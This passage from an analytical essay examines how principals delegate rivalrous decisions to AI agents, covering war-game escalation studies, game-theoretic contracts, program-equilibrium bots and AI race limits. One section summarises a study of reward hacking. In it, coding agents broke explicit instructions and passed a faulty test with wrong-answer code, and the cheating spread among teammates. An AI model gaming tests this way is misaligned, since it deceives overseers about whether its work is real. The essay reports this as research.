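| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% |

The increase with three agents fits the market result that more rivals make matters worse, and it may have happened simply because there was one more agent that could attack. If each of two agents attacked independently 41 percent of the time, 65 percent of games would end in an attack. Adding a third agent with the same attack rate would raise the figure to 79 percent, close to what Chupilkin found. The calculation is rough because some models were far more warlike than others, but it suggests that individual agents need not have become much more aggressive. Their written reasoning did, however, shift toward striking first and fear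 of being vulnerable.

Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the contest. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Adding a request of fewer than 50 words to think about ways to reduce tension before acting lowered the average escalation score by 57 percent. Making the model's word choice less random lowered it by 48 percent.

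These results show that a principal can make an agent gentler with almost no effort, but not that the principal would want to. All eight countries received the same request, so the results don't show what happens to a country that restrains its agent when the others don't. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals.

Researchers can also design a game whose rules determine the best move. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the other country and wins the game. Launching is always the best move, so recommending it may simply be a correct reading of the rules. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. According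 to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

Simulations can therefore show that a kind of escalation is possible and which changes make it more or less common among particular models, but not how likely a real government's or company's agent is to escalate, because that depends on its model, instructions, opponents and stakes. Chupilkin and Payne both warn that their scenarios are artificial. In all of these studies, the researchers also assigned the agents. To test a loyal counselor's advice directly, they would have to let principals choose between gentle and aggressive agents, show each side the other's choice, and compare the results with those of principals who kept control.

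### Cheating that spreads among teammates

Aggressive conduct might also spread because agents copy one another, even if no principal or counselor recommends it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The conduct studied was reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents were teammates, so none of them gained by beating another.

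Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

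Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams where agents could read their teammates' submissions, 94 percent of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Most experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

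Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but some agents cheated without one. In the first round of one experiment, 33 percent cheated before they had any teammates' work to read. A follow-up traced this to a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that saw the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not see it. A principal that tells its agents it will accept whatever wins might encourage rule-breaking in the same way, although Vaid tested only programming tasks.

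Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests two explanations that could both be true. Agents may take acceptance as a sign that the team tolerates the cheat, and they may learn how to do it from the code. Rejection removes that sign, but agents can still see the code.

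Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabeled work from six neighbors. With one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbors at random after the start, so the team experiments are better evidence that seeing cheating causes agents to cheat.

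The habit of cheating did not always carry over to new work. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

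These results suggest that if an agent is visible to rivals, their agents could learn from it how to act aggressively. They don't show that rival agents would copy each other, since a rival might distrust or ignore the other side's methods. The risk is more immediate within a principal's own team, where one agent that breaks the rules to win could lead the others to do the same.

Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent told the team about the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it.

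## What else the counselor could recommend

In the market where the price is 60 minus total output, the counselor recommended an aggressive manager partly because each owner could choose only the size of the sales bonus. With more options, even a counselor who cares only about its own principal may find a better recommendation.

Better control of the agents would not be enough. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proves that principals can lose arbitrarily much even when every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and pursues it without error. In a case based on the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a highway worth 6 to the passenger and a coast road worth 2. Congestion costs each passenger 3 if both cars take the highway and 2 if both take the coast road. The highway is better for each passenger whatever the other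 car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the highway, each passenger would average 4.

### Agents whose restraint is conditional

A conditional agent holds back only if the rival or the rival's agent does too. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when principals can all see each other's contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no principal can do better without another doing worse.

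*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) describes contracts that pay an agent more as his principal's payoff rises, but only up to a target. In the two-firm market, the firms' combined profit is highest, at 900, when they sell 30 units in total. Suppose each manager gets a share of his firm's profit up to 450 and nothing for profit beyond that. If each firm sells 15 units, both reach the target and neither manager has a reason to sell more.

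Owner 1 cannot gain by hiring a more aggressive manager instead. If firm 2's manager still reaches his target, at most 450 of the 900 is left for her. If he cannot reach it, he maximizes profit like an ordinary manager, and the most she can earn against an ordinary manager is also 450.

The contract's weakness is that it pays the manager the same for many different actions. When firm 1 sells 15 units, firm 2's manager reaches his target with any output from 15 to 30. He is therefore indifferent between selling 15 and selling 30, though selling 30 would halve firm 1's profit. Merzoni argues that because of this flat pay, the result would not survive if owners also had to motivate their managers to work. In this simplified version, both managers could also settle at 20 units, where neither can reach his target by changing only his own output, so the result depends on each expecting the other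 to hold back.

A contract can instead refer directly to the rival's contract, as in a 2006 model by Katz that Merzoni describes. Suppose owner 1 tells her manager to sell 15 units if firm 2's contract contains the same clause, and otherwise pays him the usual bonus of 12.

| Owner 1's contract | Profit if firm 2 pays no bonus | Profit if firm 2 pays a bonus of 12 | Profit if firm 2 has the conditional contract |
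|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 400 | 256 | 256 |
| Bonus of 12 | 448 | 288 | 288 |
| Conditional contract | 448 | 288 | 450 |

The conditional contract never earns less than the bonus, and it earns 162 more when the other firm also has a conditional contract. A loyal counselor can therefore recommend it without relying on the other firm's goodwill. Governments already make similar arrangements. For example, Pennsylvania exempts workers from its income tax if they live in a state that offers Pennsylvanians the same exemption.

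The two owners still have to choose the same clause. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, proved that with flexible enough contracts, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each principal at least what it could secure alone. An owner who can decide how strongly her manager reacts to the rival's output can make it unprofitable for the rival to move away from almost any pair of outputs. The market had a single outcome, 288 each, only because a sales bonus shifts a manager's output without changing how strongly he reacts. With richer contracts, one counselor might propose 15 units each while the other proposes 20 for its own principal and 10 for the rival. If each contract then treats the other as a refusal, both owners earn 288 again.

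Owners must also be unable to change the terms secretly. Polo and Tedeschi found that a contract can withstand secret renegotiation if side payments waste some money, however little, and waste more as they get larger. Merzoni lets owners renegotiate but assumes that everyone sees the final contracts before the managers choose their outputs. In this model, each manager accepts a salary that is adequate only if both firms hold back. If firm 2 then adopts a more aggressive contract, firm 1's manager threatens to quit unless he gets a new contract, and both firms return to the usual bonuses. In the example without costs, the owners could each sustain the same profit this way, at any level from 288 to 450, without openly agreeing to cooperate.

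In a market, this restraint comes at the buyers' expense. Their surplus is 1,152 when both owners pay a bonus of 12, but only 450 when the firms sell 15 units each. *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2020) argues that antitrust authorities should look at contracts that reward a manager for rivals' profits, because these can produce the same result as collusion without an explicit agreement. Such a contract is credible to the rival because it is visible, so a prosecutor can see it too. A loyal counselor therefore has to subtract the expected cost of an investigation from the owner's gain, even if it gives no weight to the buyers' losses.

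### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents can apply such conditions themselves if each can read the other's code before acting. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes two programs that do this in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two exact copies cooperate, and a program that always defects cannot take advantage of CliqueBot. But one extra space in the code of one copy makes both defect.

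FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each might seem stuck waiting for a proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why they cooperate.

P is the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If a proof of P exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this conditional, even without knowing whether P has a proof. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a suitable formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. If the other program were going to defect, FairBot would find no proof that the other program cooperates, provided the system proves only true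 statements.

If the two owners let FairBots choose between no bonus and a bonus of 12, each would earn 400 instead of 288. As with a published prompt, the hard part is verifying that the displayed code is what makes the decision.

It is also much harder to prove how a language model will behave than how a short program will. *Math for AI safety* mentions an automated system that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. But a language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read a rule like FairBot's from them. A principal might therefore do better to put the condition in a short program that controls the agent's budget or access. A rival could inspect that program more easily than the model.

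### Giving the agent different instructions

A principal can sometimes help both sides by giving its own agent false information. In the two-firm market, users who understated their costs to their learning programs ended up in a prisoner's dilemma, but Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which the same kind of manipulation leaves both users better off. The table lists Row's payoff first, and Column's payoffs in the bottom row are illustrative.

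| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Row plays bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is better for Row whatever Column does. If both users enter their true payoffs, Row's program learns to play bottom, Column's learns to answer with left, and each user gets 2. Row would get 3 if its program played top, because Column's program would then learn to play right, but a program with Row's true payoffs will not play top.

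Suppose Row's user tells the program that top-left is worth 5 instead of 1. The programs then settle into a mixture in which Row's program plays top 50% of the time and Column's program plays right 75% of the time. Row's true payoff rises to 3 on average and Column's to 2.5. If Row's user enters a much larger number, Column's program almost always plays right and Row's true average payoff is close to 3.5.

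Column's user now has a reason to misinform its program too. If the user enters slightly less than 4 for top-left, Row's program shifts toward top. With entries of 101 for Row and 3.9 for Column, Row gets about 3.1 and Column about 3.7. More extreme entries bring the payoffs close to 3 for Row and 4 for Column. Row loses part of its earlier gain but still gets well over the 2 it got by telling the truth.

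Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a player with a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do) has a reason to misinform its program whenever moving first would change the outcome and users can alter their entries enough. Whether the other side also gains depends on the game. Row also takes a risk. If Column's program fails to adapt and keeps playing left, Row's program will mostly play top and get 1, the worst payoff in the table.

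### Making a clash less costly

Two principals may both want to avoid a clash but disagree about who should give way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can keep going or swerve. A coin toss to decide who swerves would prevent a crash. But if each driver expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will agree to the toss.

A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it, however the original game would have gone. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Swerving is always better for player 2, so a rational player 2 would never concede without an agreement.

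Under the agreement, both players secretly write down "dare" or "swerve" and then reveal their choices. Their next actions depend on what they wrote.

| What they wrote | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 3 |
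| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which preserves the strategic situation. In both versions, daring is the better choice only if the chance that the other player dares is below one in six. Players who reason from the payoffs should therefore make the same choices as before. No outcome is worse for either player, so each player's counselor can recommend the agreement without predicting who would have won.

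Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022, and considered principals who tell their delegates to play as if the payoffs were different. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation instead. Each program first computes what the two would have done by default. If that outcome would be wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with one that is better for both. A principal can therefore keep its aggressive agent and still reduce the damage when two such agents meet.

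The argument assumes that nobody uses an option that is always worse than another, and that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for people, who may fear a loss of 2 from a crash less than a loss of 9, even if the other payoffs have changed to match. If the agreement led two players to dare when they would otherwise both have swerved, each would get −2 instead of 3.

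The players must also be able to bind themselves jointly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments that others can check afterwards, which may be easier than inspecting an agent's code in advance. Some games have no such improvement unless the players can do more than choose their actions together. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write down, improvements exist in nearly every game where the total payoff is not fixed.

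### Combining pay with the structure of the firm

An owner can change her firm's structure as well as her manager's pay. *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry* (Vroom, 2006) considers two firms that first choose their structure and then decide how much weight a manager's pay should put on the rival's profit. In a centralized firm, one unit makes and sells the product. In a decentralized firm, the marketing department buys the product from the production department at an internal price. This price is normally above the true cost of production, so marketing sells less than it otherwise would.

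Choosing only the managers' pay or only the firm's structure leads to a prisoner's dilemma. If both firms are centralized and can choose only pay, then in the symmetric equilibrium each manager loses a third of a dollar for every dollar the rival earns, and each firm earns 337.5, compared with 400 under ordinary pay. If the firms can choose only their structure, both would earn more than 400 if both decentralized, but each prefers to centralize regardless of what the other does.

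When the firms choose both, the outcome can reverse. If the production department can set whatever internal price is best for itself, one firm decentralizes, the other stays centralized, and each sells 15 units and earns 450.

The decentralized firm's marketing manager has a very aggressive contract, under which he loses 3 for every 1 the rival earns. But he also pays an internal price of 60 per unit, the most any buyer would pay. Together, these incentives lead him to sell exactly as many units as the rival. The rival's owner knows that if her firm expands, he will too, so she pays her own manager to maximize the two firms' combined profit. The aggressive contract looks hostile on its own, but here it is part of a conditional agent.

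The result depends on the production department's bargaining power. If the department has somewhat less power, both firms decentralize, and if it has little, both earn less than 400. The result also requires that everyone can see the structure and the pay. Vroom was not sure that companies would still choose different structures in a market with more than two firms.

General Electric and Westinghouse, for decades the two main makers of turbine generators, differed in a similar way. General Electric emphasized decentralization and beating competitors, while Westinghouse kept tight central control. Vroom offers them as an illustration, not as evidence that either company chose its structure to influence the other.

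### Racing while seeking a common limit

A counselor can, without contradiction, advise a principal both to race now and to seek a limit that binds everyone. Racing may be the best response to rivals who race, but the principal would be better off if nobody were allowed to race so hard.

In the illustration with three equal racers, when all three had aggressive agents, the risk of disaster was 80 percent and each racer expected 1/15, or about 0.07. Capping each racer's haste at 10 would cut the risk to 30 percent, and each would expect about 0.23. But a racer who secretly broke the rule and raised its haste to about 25 could expect 0.31. The cap therefore needs inspections, and penalties large enough to cancel that gain.

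In 2026, the heads of several AI companies supported a slowdown while their companies continued to compete. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

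A shared delay hurts a company's chances much less than pausing alone. In the earlier example of two closely matched teams, team B's chance of finishing first fell from one-half to one-third if it alone paused for a month, but it would stay at one-half if both teams had to pause. A company head can therefore race while there is no rule and still ask for one without being inconsistent. However, the company risks little by asking if it expects no government to agree. Supporting specific terms that would restrict the company itself would be better evidence of sincerity.

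David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Whether a limit serves the leaders depends on its terms. In the race described earlier, between a favorite that builds safer systems and an underdog, three limits have very different effects.

| Limit | Haste of favorite and underdog | Disaster risk | Favorite expects | Underdog expects |
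|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 and 24 | 48% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Both cut their haste in half | 18 and 12 | 24% | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| The same cap for both | 18 and 18 | 30% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| A limit that favors the leader | 27 and 3 | 21% | 0.72 | 0.07 |

The limit that favors the leader is the safest of the three, but it leaves the underdog worse off than having no limit. The underdog's counselor should therefore advise against it and propose either of the others. The leader's counselor would prefer the most unequal limit that the underdog would still accept. So the objection that limits serve the leaders is a good reason to examine the terms, but not to reject every limit.

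Advice to race now can still undermine the search for a limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a side that races convinces others that they must race too. An agent that nobody can recall would also keep racing after its principal had signed an agreement. If the principal commits to an agent at all, the counselor should recommend instructing it to slow down once a verified common limit takes effect.

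### When delegation made people more cooperative

Some experiments suggest that handing decisions to an agent can itself help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which participants chose or programmed an agent before a game began. In one bargaining experiment, people acted more fairly through a programmed agent than when they bargained directly.

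Another experiment used a collective risk dilemma, where group members contribute toward a shared goal and risk a loss if the group falls short. Groups succeeded significantly more often when their members chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own. In a version where participants could revise their programs, they kept aiming for the goal and seemed less discouraged by a bad first round than people who played without agents.

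Han and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as a commitment, because participants who had already chosen a strategy could not abandon it in anger or disappointment when others contributed too little. In Huck and colleagues' market experiment, by contrast, managers who chose their own outputs punished rivals who had aggressive contracts, at some cost to themselves. A fixed agent can therefore protect a principal from its own temper, even if it doesn't make the rival back down.

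Participants in the collective risk experiments earned very unequal amounts, though, and most said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. A counselor loyal to one principal would need to know whether that principal was likely to gain, since some members could lose even when the group succeeded.

Agents that cooperate unconditionally may also be exploited. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people, and were keen to take advantage of them. Other studies found that delegation made dishonesty more likely, and that people preferred agents that would cheat for them without being explicitly told to. The groups in the collective risk dilemma also shared a goal, which rivals for a single prize do not. Those experiments therefore support using a fixed agent to sustain cooperation among people who mostly want it,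 but give less reason to expect it to restrain a rival.

### What honest advice has to disclose

A counselor that compares only a gentle agent with an aggressive one can state every number correctly and still mislead the principal. For example, before advising owner 1 to use a sales bonus of 12, it should tell her that a conditional contract would earn at least as much if both firms can verify the terms. If no court would enforce such a contract, or it would probably break antitrust law, the counselor should give that as its reason for recommending the bonus.

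The counselor should also state what its forecast assumes about the rival, give the owner a range of results, and say which rest on evidence and which on guesswork. If it expects the other owner to follow the same advice, it should forecast a profit of 288 and present 448 as the exception. It should add that refusing the bonus alone would leave her with even less, so that she doesn't mistake a warning about the joint outcome for advice to refuse it by herself.

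Finally, the counselor has to specify which decisions the owner would no longer control, for how long, and who could release her from the commitment. For an AI agent, the counselor also has to say whether it could appoint other agents or change its own instructions, and whether the principal's staff could still do the work if they had to take it back. A principal may reasonably give up some control for a large enough gain, but it can't judge the trade without knowing what it would give up.
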